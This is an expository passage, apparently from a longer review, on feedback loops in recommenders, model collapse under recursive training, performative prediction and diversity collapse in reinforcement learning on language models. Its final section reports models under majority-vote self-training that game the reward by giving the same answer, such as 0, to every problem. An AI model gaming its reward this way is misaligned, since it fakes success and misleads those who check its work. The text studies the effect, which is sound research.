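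Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared M and d for 57 questions from three experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, but for only 5 of the 29 where it was not. In van de Rijt's experiment, the questions with a large jump happened to be those where one option was much more appealing, so that option always ended up in the lead. In an experiment by Macy and colleagues, American participants learned only whether Democrats or Republicans in their world supported a statement more, so a one-point lead had the same effect as a large one. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party less inclined to agree ended up supporting the statement more in at least one world.

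The score of 27 out of 28 probably overstates the theory's accuracy. Some of the questions came from worlds of only 100 people, with at least ten worlds per question. If participants ignore one another and each has a 45% chance of choosing the less appealing option, that option will still win a majority in at least one of ten such worlds about 76% of the time. A small d makes these accidental majorities more likely and also makes M more likely to exceed d. The journal version, *The marginal majority effect* (2026), nevertheless keeps the conclusion that lock-in is rare when the jump is too small to offset the difference in quality.

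The finding suggests that a website takes a risk when it labels an item "most popular" without showing the counts. Visitors cannot tell a narrow lead from a wide one, and the label alone may make a narrow lead permanent.

### Why models of recommenders disagree

Mathematical models of popularity give opposite results on whether history affects the outcome. Much of the difference depends on whether users' choices bring in outside data.

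Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016), in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, found a single limit. In their model, a buyer follows a recommendation with probability α and otherwise follows a fixed personal taste. The recommendation is a random item from the past purchases of someone the buyer trusts. If everyone has the same taste, choosing a product with probability b, and everyone draws on the same pool of purchases, the probability that the next buyer chooses it at market share x is

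f(x) = (1 − α)b + αx,

so the drift is (1 − α)(b − x). The only stable point is b, the share the product would have had without recommendations. Any fixed amount of independent taste is enough, although a small amount acts slowly. A deviation shrinks as n^(−0.8) when buyers follow 20% of recommendations, but only as n^(−0.1) when they follow 90%. If they always follow them, the pool becomes a Pólya urn.

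In the general model, where tastes and friendships vary, Bressan and colleagues proved that the expected shares converge. They left the convergence of single runs as an open problem, though their simulations supported it. On six real social networks with α at 20%, recommendations changed a product's total share by at most 0.2%. But when they added a "media tycoon" who influenced everyone and always recommended the same product, that product's share rose by 5% to 50%, depending on the network and on users' tastes.

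The result also depends on recommendations being proportional to past sales. If the chance of recommending a product is instead proportional to its share raised to the power β, the slope of f at one half is αβ for two equally appealing products. An even split then stops being stable once αβ exceeds 1. Bressan and colleagues simulated β = 2 with α = 0.2, so αβ was 0.4, and repeated runs with the same settings ended in nearly the same place, as this condition predicts. If buyers had followed recommendations more than half the time, the runs could have ended in different places.

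In *Swayed by Friends or by the Crowd?*, Abbassi, Aperjis and Huberman (2011) asked people to choose between two hotels with different star ratings and different numbers of recommendations from friends. One additional star roughly doubled the odds of choosing a hotel, while one additional friend's recommendation raised them by 22%. The researchers then used these estimates to simulate choices in a network of 1,589 people, one person at a time. Market shares converged in each run, but usually to different values from one run to the next.

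The crucial assumption is that the simulated people rate the option they chose with a random draw centred on its current average, so their ratings contain no information about its quality. The average then has no drift, like the share of red in Pólya's urn. If it starts from a single rating and new ratings have a standard deviation of one star, its limit has a standard deviation of about 0.8 stars across runs, ignoring the ends of the scale. If people instead rated each option around its true quality, the average would converge to that quality in every run. The ratings would then no longer create differences, though influence among friends might still do so within close-knit groups.

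Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, changed a different assumption by letting a user's interest in an item change when they see it. They call the loop degenerate if interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. In the model by Bressan and colleagues, personal taste pulls the system back, but it can't do so here because taste itself changes.

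Researchers have also studied whether recommenders make users more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that learn from behaviour their own earlier suggestions had influenced. Users' choices became more similar without a matching gain in the benefit they got from the items. This homogenisation can occur without path dependence. If a recommender pushes everyone towards the same ten songs in every rerun, users become alike and the result is predictable. By Music Lab's measures, inequality would be high and unpredictability low. A recommender could also make users' choices more varied but less predictable, by sending different users to different songs while chance determines who gets which.

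### Changing the ranking rule

A site can weaken the loop by correcting clicks for position. In the earlier example, 80% of visitors read the top link and 40% read the lower one, so the site can count each click on the lower link twice. A's score then grows 1.5 times as fast as B's whichever is on top, and A ends up on top in every run. The correction for unequal patrols uses the same principle.

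An approximate correction is enough. Suppose the site counts each click on the lower link c times. A catches up from below if c is above 1.33 and stays ahead once on top if c is below 3, so any weight between these values leads to the right order. With a weight above 3, whichever link is lower gains faster, and the two keep changing places.

Correcting for position does not help if popularity itself changes what people want. Analytis and colleagues give the example of social networking apps, which are more useful when more people use them. Clicks then reflect a real preference, but users might have preferred a different app if early users had chosen differently. Music Lab's first experiment also suggests that correcting for position is not enough, because its worlds diverged although every participant saw the songs in a random order.

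Random placement can also break the lock-in. If the site shows the two links in random order to a fraction of visitors and counts everybody's clicks equally, B can no longer stay on top once that fraction exceeds 40%. But randomising loses clicks when A would have been on top anyway. Visitors click 0.64 times on average when A is on top, 0.56 times when B is, and 0.60 times when the order is random, so randomising for 40% of visitors loses 0.016 clicks per visitor. Without randomising, B locks in in 19% of runs, and the site loses about as many clicks per visitor, averaged over all runs.

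Ranking the links using only the clicks of visitors who saw a random order loses far fewer clicks. Any fraction of such visitors then leads to the right order eventually, because B's position for everyone else no longer affects its score. If 1% of visitors see a random order, B still leads after 10,000 visitors in only about 3% of runs, and the loss is at most 0.0004 clicks per visitor. The method would take longer with thousands of items, since the clicks of the same few visitors would have to rank them all.

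New items face a harder version of the problem because they start with no clicks. Suppose A is better than B, but A is new and B already has 1,000 clicks. If the site ranks by total clicks, A starts below B and falls another 80 clicks behind, on average, with every 1,000 visitors. The site can fix this by temporarily ranking A first. The gap then closes after about 3,100 visitors, and A will almost certainly stay ahead if the site keeps it on top for a while after that.

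A boost can also promote a worse link, which gains on the old link while the site keeps it on top and catches up after about 12,500 visitors. A shorter boost of 5,000 visitors would prevent this, leaving a better new link about 600 clicks ahead and a worse one about 600 behind. But the right length depends on the old link's total clicks. Against a link with a million clicks, a better new link would need the top slot for about three million visitors. Ranking by clicks per reader avoids this problem, because a new link then has to match the old link's click rate rather than its total.

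## Models retrained on data they influenced or generated

A website's ranking system influences which links visitors click, but the click data still comes from people. A generative model can itself produce the text or images from which its successor learns. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models retrained on earlier models' output first lose rare content and later produce nonsense, a process known as model collapse. Training on model output is already common. According to Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, such output makes up over 98% of the data in some documented pipelines for alignment, which trains a model to behave as its developers intend.

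The term "model collapse" has become vague. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review that found eight definitions. The term can refer to a model losing rare items, losing all variety or moving away from the truth, and these changes can happen at very different speeds.

### Resampling until one item remains

The simplest version of the loop replaces the neural network with a list of probabilities for a fixed set of items, such as words, facts or kinds of picture. In each generation, the model produces N samples, and the next model gives each item a probability equal to its share of those samples. The operator then discards the old data. This is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, with items in place of gene variants.

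If an item has probability p, its expected share of the next N samples is also p, so the drift is zero, as in Pólya's urn. The actual share differs from p by a random amount with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). Unlike in Pólya's urn, these changes do not shrink with time, because each generation is trained only on the previous generation's samples. The share therefore fluctuates until it reaches 0 or 100%, where it stays. Since the expected share never changes, an item that starts at 3% has a 3% chance of reaching 100%.

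Diversity can be measured as the probability that two random outputs of the model are different items. Two outputs of the next model are two random picks from the N samples drawn from the current model. With probability 1/N, both picks are the same sample. Otherwise they are two independent outputs of the current model. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation, and with 1,000 samples it halves about every 693 generations. The starting diversity is also the probability that two separate copies of the system end on different items, because each copy's chance of ending on a given item equals that item's starting probability.

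Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that the same collapse happens in much more general settings, including continuous ones such as images. If each model fits its data exactly and learns only from its predecessors' samples, the models' output converges with probability one to a single random point. In the proof, the average of any bounded measurement of the output, such as the brightness of a picture, is a martingale, so it must converge. The limit must be a single point because resampling changes any distribution that is spread over more than one.

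Averages over many runs can hide collapse in individual runs. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) consider a chain of models that each estimate the variance of a bell curve from their predecessor's samples. In almost every run the variance shrinks towards zero, but the average across runs stays correct at every generation because a few runs have very large variances.

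When N, the number of samples per generation, is large, total collapse is slow, but rare items disappear much sooner. An item with a probability of one in 1,000 is missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the time until a model loses its first item. The chance that a particular item with starting probability p has vanished by generation t is about e^(−2Np/t), so with 100,000 samples per generation, an item that starts at one in 1,000 lasts a median of about 290 generations. They tested the formula on a small neural network that predicted sequences of 30 states and was retrained on 100,000 samples each time. Over 100 random seeds, the first loss came after an average of 311 retrainings. The spread across seeds closely matched the formula, which has no adjustable parameters.

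Distinctive phrases can disappear even when their individual words are common. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) fitted a simple model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. The model predicts each word from the previous two. Over ten generations, rare three-word sequences vanished, so the model fell back on shorter contexts and its prose became more generic.

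### Filters and built-in preferences

Biologists call random changes in shares "genetic drift", although these are the changes that remain when the drift function is zero. Riis contrasts genetic drift with selection, which occurs when people or software filter what gets published and therefore what later models learn from.

Even a slight filter can outweigh chance. Suppose a filter makes one of two items 1% more likely than the other to enter the training data. If the favoured item starts with a 10% share and each generation has 1,000 samples, a standard approximation from population genetics puts its chance of taking over at 86%, compared with 10% without the filter. Larger samples have less noise, so weaker preferences can decide the outcome.

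Which structure survives in the text depends on how text is selected for publication. In Riis's model, writers look several words ahead before they choose the next one. If they simply publish what they generate, the public text converges to a state where short contexts predict it fully and looking ahead no longer helps. If text is selected for quality, correctness or novelty, and meeting the standard requires structure that short contexts cannot produce, some of that structure can persist indefinitely.

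A learner's built-in preferences can also cause drift. Suppose each new model trains on 1,000 generated samples but behaves as if it had also seen ten more that reflect its own preferences. On average, its output then moves about 1% of the way towards those preferences in each generation, and half the original difference is gone after 70 generations. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007, as Guo and colleagues recount, that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' initial assumptions, whatever data the first one saw. The chain's eventual output therefore reflects those assumptions rather than the world.

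Gilestro measured these tendencies in small networks. Networks that generated sequences assigned some probability to items absent from their training data, which slowed collapse. An image generator overproduced its most common outputs and collapsed faster than expected from resampling alone.

### Replacing or keeping old data

Larger samples slow the loss of diversity. If generation t uses N(t) samples, expected diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/N(t), so some of it survives forever only if the sum of 1/N(t) over all generations is finite. Xu and colleagues found the same threshold for estimating the mean of a bell curve, where each generation adds an error whose variance is inversely proportional to its sample size. With a constant sample size, the variance of the total error after T generations is T times the variance of the first error. It never exceeds twice the first variance if the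 sample size doubles each generation. Growth in proportion to the generation number is slightly too slow to keep the variance bounded, and estimators with a substantial bias need even faster growth.

The threshold matters less in practice than in theory. If generation t uses 100t samples, diversity tends to zero, but only as t^(−0.01), so the number of generations must increase by a factor of 2^100 for diversity to halve.

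Keeping old data also helps preserve diversity. If a pool starts with 1,000 real samples, and each generation adds 1,000 samples from the current model before retraining on everything, the newest samples make up half the pool after the first addition, then a third, then a quarter. This is a Pólya urn that gains balls in batches. Because each batch is a smaller share of the pool, the pool settles into a random mix instead of a single item. It loses only about 0.06% of its expected diversity over all future generations, compared with 0.1% in a single generation when new samples replace the old data.

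Each item's share still settles at a value that depends on chance. For an item that starts at 10%, the standard deviation of the final share across runs is about 0.76 percentage points, which is less than the 0.95-point sampling error of the original 1,000 real samples.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models no longer collapsed when trained on an accumulating mix of real and synthetic data. Their result shifted attention from whether models train on synthetic data to whether that data replaces the real data. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens earlier results on simple statistical models by proving convergence in individual runs, not only on average. It finds that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in use.

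Accumulating data preserves the starting point, which helps if the first dataset was good. If that dataset left out most speakers of a dialect, the accumulated data will leave them out too, and adding more generated text will not correct the omission.

### How outside data weaken the starting point

If each sample comes from a fixed outside source with probability a, and from the current model otherwise, an item that has vanished can return, so a share of zero is no longer an absorbing state. In each generation, the expected share of each item moves a fraction a of the way towards its share in the source. Borkar proved that the model's long-run distribution matches the source on average, although individual generations are noisier.

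He left open whether there is only one possible long-run pattern, which a correct average does not guarantee. Points spread evenly around a small circle have the same average position as points spread evenly around a larger circle with the same centre, but the two sets have no points in common. Two copies of a system could also have the same average but behave differently.

For pure resampling, tracing each sample's ancestry settles the question. A sample in generation n either came from outside or copies a random sample from generation n − 1, which itself either came from outside or copies an earlier one. The chain of copies reaches the starting model only if it avoids the outside source n times in a row, which has probability (1 − a)^n. With N samples, the probability that any of them traces back to the start is therefore at most

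N(1 − a)^n.

If no sample in a generation traces back to the starting data, the same outside samples and copying choices would have produced that generation from any other start. The chance that any sample does trace back tends to zero if a fixed share of each generation's data, however small, comes from outside. The start's influence therefore also tends to zero, and the process is ergodic. With 100,000 samples per generation, the upper bound on this chance falls below 1% after about 1,600 generations if 1% of the data come from outside, and after about 150 if 10% do. The argument relies on each sample from inside the process being a copy of one earlier sample, so it does not carry over directly to neural networks, which combine what they learn from many samples.

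The model's lasting diversity depends on the number of outside samples rather than their share. Gilestro found that when each generation adds m outside samples to a much larger number of generated ones, long-run diversity is about 2m/(2m + 1) of the source's. One outside sample per generation preserves two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve 95%.

But how quickly the starting point fades does depend on the share of outside data. With ten outside samples in a million, the model would eventually be almost as diverse as the source, but an error in its starting probabilities would take about 69,000 generations to halve. Protecting rare items takes many more samples. An item that makes up one in 10,000 of the real data has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. In one of Gilestro's simulations with ten topics, using all the outside data for one topic preserved about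 half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyses retraining on datasets so large that sampling noise disappears. Without outside data, the model and its errors then never change. If outside data make up a fraction a(t) of the training set in round t, that round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a(t). Unless some round uses only outside data, the error tends to zero exactly when the sum a(1) + a(2) + a(3) + ... is infinite. The error therefore still tends to zero if the outside fraction shrinks like 1/t, but not if it shrinks like 1/t². The same condition guarantees that a dropped option will be tried again endlessly.

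Outside data act much more slowly if the operator also keeps everything the model has generated. Suppose each round adds r units of outside data and g units from the current model. The generated data have the same mix as the pool, so they leave the mix unchanged but make the pool bigger. The outside data make up about r/(t(r + g)) of the pool in round t, and the error falls as

t^(−r/(r + g)).

| Outside share of new data | Rounds needed to halve the error if the operator discards old data | Increase in the number of rounds needed to halve it if the operator keeps all data |
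|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4-fold |
| 10% | 7 | 1,024-fold |
| 1% | 69 | about 10^30-fold |

Keeping all data thus protects diversity but can make an early error permanent in practice, even though the loop has a single correct limit.

All these results assume that a model reproduces its data faithfully, but developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even likelier. Suppose two answers are equally common in the outside data and the operator replaces the training set each round. Sampling at temperature T multiplies a small deviation from an even split by 1/T, and mixing in outside data multiplies it by 1 − a, where a is the outside data's share of each training set. The deviation shrinks only if a is greater than 1 − T, so at a temperature of 0.9, outside data must make up more than 10% of each training set. With 5%, one answer settles at about 89% and the other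 at 11%, and chance in the early rounds can decide which answer becomes the more common one.

Suitable outside data may also be hard to find. Riis points out that earlier models and filters have already influenced the public text record, so newly collected web pages are not fully outside data.

### Predictions that change outcomes

A model can influence the data it is later trained on without generating them. If a video site predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, it displays the video more prominently, and people may then watch it for longer. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for such cases in 2020. Hardt describes a predictor as performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to produces the same predictor. Early results showed that retraining converges to a stable predictor if the predictor's influence on the data is small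 enough.

Hardt asks what happens when the influence is large. Let s be the part of a video's average watch time that does not depend on the site's prediction, and let f(t) be the prediction in round t. If the average watch time is s + β × f(t), retraining to minimise the squared error gives

f(t + 1) = s + β × f(t).

With s = 2 minutes and β = 0.8, the prediction converges to 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 minutes from any starting value. For a video with s = 1, it converges to 5 minutes. Each prediction converges to five times s, so feedback doesn't change the order of the two videos.

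If β is above 1, the initial prediction can matter forever. Suppose β is 1.2, video A has s = 2 and video B has s = 1, but A starts with a prediction of 0 and B with a prediction of 6. Both predictions grow without limit, and B stays ahead. This lock-in involves no chance. Actual watch times cannot grow forever, so the formula must eventually fail, but the wrong order could last until it does.

Hardt's first remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. A penalty of strength δ divides the right-hand side of the formula by 1 + δ, and retraining converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, A settles at 6.7 minutes and B at 3.3, and A takes the lead in the fifth round. Developers usually add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. Here the penalty makes the predictions settle at the same values wherever they start.

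If only the order matters, the site can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed size after every round. Hardt proved that the predictions' relative sizes then converge to those of s for any positive β, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to s. If prominence accounts for 90% of the response and quality for 10%, his measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least 10% per round.

These guarantees about order require feedback to be equally strong for every item. Suppose A has s = 2 and β = 0.2, while B has s = 1 and β = 0.8 because prominence helps it more. A settles at 2.5 minutes and B at 5. Every run converges to the same limit, which wrongly puts the weaker video ahead. Hardt's analysis also covers this case, and he notes that the limit need not be proportional to the stable signal.

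In principle, an operator can use three successive models to measure the feedback. If a prediction rises by 2 minutes in one round and by 1.6 in the next, β must be 0.8 in a model without a penalty, and the operator can calculate the limit without waiting for the predictions to converge. This assumes that the data contain no noise and that s and β stay constant.

### Why patrols can still run away

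Hardt's results are consistent with the finding that software can send every patrol to one area, because the systems observe different things. In Hardt's analysis, a model can change how often each kind of case appears in the data, but every kind must keep appearing. The model also learns the average outcome for each kind. Patrol software that predicted crimes found per visit would learn the 10% and 11% discovery rates of the earlier example from any mix of patrols that kept visiting both areas.

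The runaway urn learns from raw counts instead, which are roughly proportional to police visits. No part of the count is independent of the patrols, so s is zero. If the software retrained each week on that week's discoveries alone, the ratio of A's patrols to B's would shrink by a factor of 1.1 every week, leaving aside chance. From an even start, A would have less than 1% of patrols after 50 weeks. Rescaling cannot help because there is no stable signal to recover, though residents' reports can supply one.

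A lender that learns averages still violates the other assumption if it rejects everyone in some group. Hardt also studies noisy training on one observation at a time, which has the stricter requirement that the data keep varying by some fixed minimum in every direction that affects the predictions. If a group appeared less and less often, the data would fail this requirement long before the group vanished.

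### What happens in real models

A small image generator can collapse quickly and completely when trained on its own output. Gilestro trained one on 30 kinds of handwritten digits (the ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then trained each new copy only on the previous copy's output. Within 15 generations, all 30 kinds had merged into one blurred shape. Adding about 10% real digits in each generation preserved all 30. The experiment had four replicates.

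Resampling cannot explain how quickly language models collapse. With 2,100 texts per generation, it would remove only about 0.14% of diversity in three generations, yet Shumailov and colleagues reported repeated phrases within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one kind of rapid collapse to the random numbers that the software uses to choose words.

The program they studied, vLLM, chooses each token by assigning a random number to every token in the vocabulary and picking the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If an operator sets a single random seed for a whole batch, every text in it gets the same random numbers at the same positions. vLLM then picks certain words at the same position in unrelated texts, and training on those texts makes the words more likely. If the next generation reuses the seed, the same random numbers favour the same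 words again. Because the noise repeats, it no longer averages out and instead keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

Liu and Han tested this on eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued thousands of passages from Wikipedia, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the continuations. The table shows how many four-word sequences were unique after three generations of StableLM-2-1.6B.

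| Random numbers shared by all texts in a batch | Random numbers reused in every generation | Unique four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Yes | No | 95.5% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% |

Seven of the eight models lost diversity quickly under the shared, reused seed but stayed diverse when each text had its own seed. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. Most conditions had only one run, but repeating a run with the same seed changed the result by at most 1.7 percentage points.

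The repeated phrases came from the seed, so copies with different seeds can get stuck on different phrases. One phrase had filled every output of the collapsed StableLM model, and it still appeared in 46% of outputs after Liu and Han gave each text its own seed again. Changing the shared seed in every generation only partly helped. Over eight generations, one phrase spread to 15% of texts in one model, and another reached 30% in a second.

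Liu and Han did not establish how many earlier reports of collapse have this cause, but they found the same pattern of seeds in a published experiment by Kazdan and colleagues on Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration of the experiment's released data, three quarters of the entries were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times.

Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations. By then, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols. Almost all of the three models' four-word sequences were still unique, so a diversity score can miss a severe decline.

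Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, found another case in which standard measures mislead. Liu repeatedly trained five models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 3,000 of their own texts. By the last generation, the smallest model, GPT-2, used connecting words such as "however" more than twice as often as at the start. Its use of question marks had fallen by 92% and its use of passive verbs by 56%. Yet standard measures suggested that its sentences had become more complex and its vocabulary more varied.

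The models did not all change in the same way. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%, which Liu attributes to a slide into the style of web forums. It would take several runs of each model to show whether chance or the models themselves caused such differences.

Guo and colleagues put LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations of training, with five random seeds per condition. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on up to 50,000 generated passages. Some runs began with ordinary text and others with artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular. They then scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In runs that began with ordinary text, LLaMA's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In runs that began with regular text, it rose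 from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

Two very different starts led to similar scores, which suggests that the model's tendencies determine where the scores settle. The evidence is not conclusive, because the score was still falling at the end and texts with equal scores can differ in content. Training a fresh copy of the same model in every generation also pulls all runs towards that model's tendencies. If each generation instead continued training the latest model, earlier generations might have more influence on the result.

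Filtering passages by quality kept LLaMA's score from falling. When Guo and colleagues kept a random 70% of passages in each generation, the score still fell to 0.33, but when they kept the 70% that a larger model rated best, it stayed at 0.48. The ratings measured whether a reader could answer questions about a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. A judge from an unrelated model family confirmed the effect. The filter protected other features less well. Irregular English verb forms, which tended to be replaced by regular ones such as "wringed", fell by 43% without the filter and by 15% with it.

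## Reinforcement learning on a language model's own answers

A program can check a maths answer against a known solution or run code to see whether it works, whereas judging the quality of a text takes a reader or another model. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses these automatic checks to train language models. The language model samples several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an update makes the right ones more likely. The model then samples its next answers from the changed probabilities.

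The checker's marks count as outside data because whether an answer is correct does not depend on the model's earlier outputs. But the checker marks only the answers the model samples. If a problem has several correct solutions and the model stops producing one of them, the marks do not show the loss. Training can therefore make a model correct more often while reducing the variety of its correct solutions, an effect known as diversity collapse.

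### How one correct solution displaces the others

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, divide the collapse into four steps, starting with the objective, which is the total probability of a correct answer. If A and B are both correct solutions to a problem, a model that always gives A scores the same as one that gives each half the time, so the objective provides no reason to keep both.

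If a model produces only solutions A and B, with equal probability, a batch of eight sampled answers will split four and four 27% of the time. In the other 73% of batches, one solution will be more common by chance.

The update then widens the gap. Lochab and colleagues analyse GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that gives each sampled answer an "advantage": its reward minus the batch's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Every correct answer in the batch has the same advantage, so a solution that came up twice as often receives twice the total push. If A and B have probabilities p_A and p_B, the expected change in log(p_A/p_B) is

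η × A⁺ × K × (p_A − p_B),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct answer and K the number of samples. Suppose A has a probability of 50% and B 30%. A batch of eight then contains four As and 2.4 Bs on average. If η × A⁺ is 0.05, one update raises the ratio of A to B by about 8%, and the next update starts from a wider gap.

Finally, solutions that appear much less than once per batch on average disappear. A solution with a probability of 10% appears in 57% of batches of eight, but one with a probability of 1% appears in only 8%. When a batch doesn't include a solution, training doesn't reinforce it, and its probability falls as the probabilities of the others rise.

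Lochab and colleagues tested this on a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it for 300 updates, with five runs from each starting point. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, one came to dominate in every run: the first in three runs and the other two in one run each. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5:1.2:1 or 4:2:1, the output that started out most likely came to dominate in all five runs for each ratio.

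### Testing the comparison with Pólya's urn

Lochab and colleagues liken this process to a Pólya urn in which the colours are correct solutions and the draws are samples. The comparison shows how early luck can compound. But reinforcement in Pólya's urn is neutral, whereas their formula favours whichever of A and B is already more likely.

Let q be A's share of the correct answers. For small steps, the expected change in q under the formula is proportional to q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is the drift function of the majority urn. An even split is unstable, and the stable points are all A and all B. Unlike in an urn, the steps do not shrink, so a small lead grows exponentially with the number of updates.

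The toy experiment supports the same conclusion. Under neutral reinforcement, a solution's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. In the 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 runs, the likeliest solution started with 41% of the probability on correct solutions, so it would have had only about a 1% chance of taking over in all five.

The difference comes from the update rule. Pólya's urn would describe training in which the developer refitted the model to all its correct answers so far, as in the retraining loops that keep old data. GRPO instead adjusts the logarithms of probabilities, so each sample multiplies a solution's weight. If the multiplier were constant, a solution sampled k times would have a weight proportional to e^(ck) for some constant c, which meets Rubin's condition for a monopoly.

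In practice, the multiplier shrinks. When every answer in a batch is correct, each reward equals the mean, so all advantages are zero and the model does not change. A model that quickly becomes reliable can therefore stop partway through a collapse. In the toy runs with unequal starts, the entropy of the correct answers (a measure of how evenly they are spread) ended at 32% of its maximum after the less unequal start and 16% after the more unequal one. Stalling would produce this result, but 300 updates may also have been too few for a full collapse.

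Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. As Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) explain in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, the best policy under this penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Training can still lose one of them. They simulated a model with two groups of correct answers, each using a different method, and trained it on batches of 8, 16 or 32 sampled answers. In 832 of 900 runs, the expected number of answers from one group fell below one per batch within 1,000 updates. It rose back above one within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

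### When a majority vote replaces the checker

A checker needs known answers, which are scarce for hard problems. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses a vote instead. The model samples many answers to a problem, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The trained model could be more accurate than the original model's majority vote.

This loop contains no outside data about which answer is right. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses a problem with two possible answers and three samples per vote. If p is the probability of the first answer, the expected change in its log odds is proportional to

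p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Ding compares this behaviour to that of a magnet and does not mention urns, but the formula is again the drift function of the majority urn. The match is not exact, because the formula describes log odds here but a share in the urn. The process again moves towards unanimity, but it can now settle on a wrong answer.

Taking more votes reduces the role of chance, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, it also makes the mistake more consistent. An answer with a probability of 60% wins a vote of three samples 65% of the time and a vote of 64 samples about 95% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors caused by sampling variation from errors caused by a wrong underlying majority. They designed their method to limit the harm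 from the first kind, because a developer generally cannot detect the second without outside supervision.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how often chance changes the winner. Let g be the initial gap in log probability between the two leading answers, and let η now be the effective step size. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with a probability close to

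P(Y > g/(σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Quartering the step size therefore halves the range of gaps in which luck matters.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update that makes the third or fourth answer less likely can also lower the probability of one of the top two. Taking smaller steps does not shrink this effect relative to the gap between those two. Training with small steps can therefore make every run settle on the answer that started second.

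Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. Before training, they measured how the answers affected one another and simulated how the answers would compete on each question. The simulations predicted the winners more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and the winning answer never changed. The initial leader won 68% of the time when 64 questions shared a training run and 83% of the time when the model trained on each question separately.

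Similar losses occur on open-ended maths problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems in three models and classed 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. Overall accuracy did not reveal these losses because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 44% to 52%, even though 54% of the problems were classed as degraded. Among the problems this model eventually got wrong, the correct answer initially won about 58% of votes, but almost none by the final third of training. Degraded problems rarely recovered.

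### One answer to every question

Majority voting can also fail across all problems at once. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of maths problems. On two of them, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.

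A model can earn the maximum reward either by always being right or by giving the same answer to every problem. Ding's explanation for why training leads to the same answer every time depends on the number of problems. A parameter that affects only one problem is updated only when that problem comes up, so with N problems its progress slows by a factor of N. Progress doesn't slow for a parameter that pushes all answers in the same direction, because it is updated on every problem. Adding problems therefore gives this shared effect more time to grow before the model settles on answers to individual problems.

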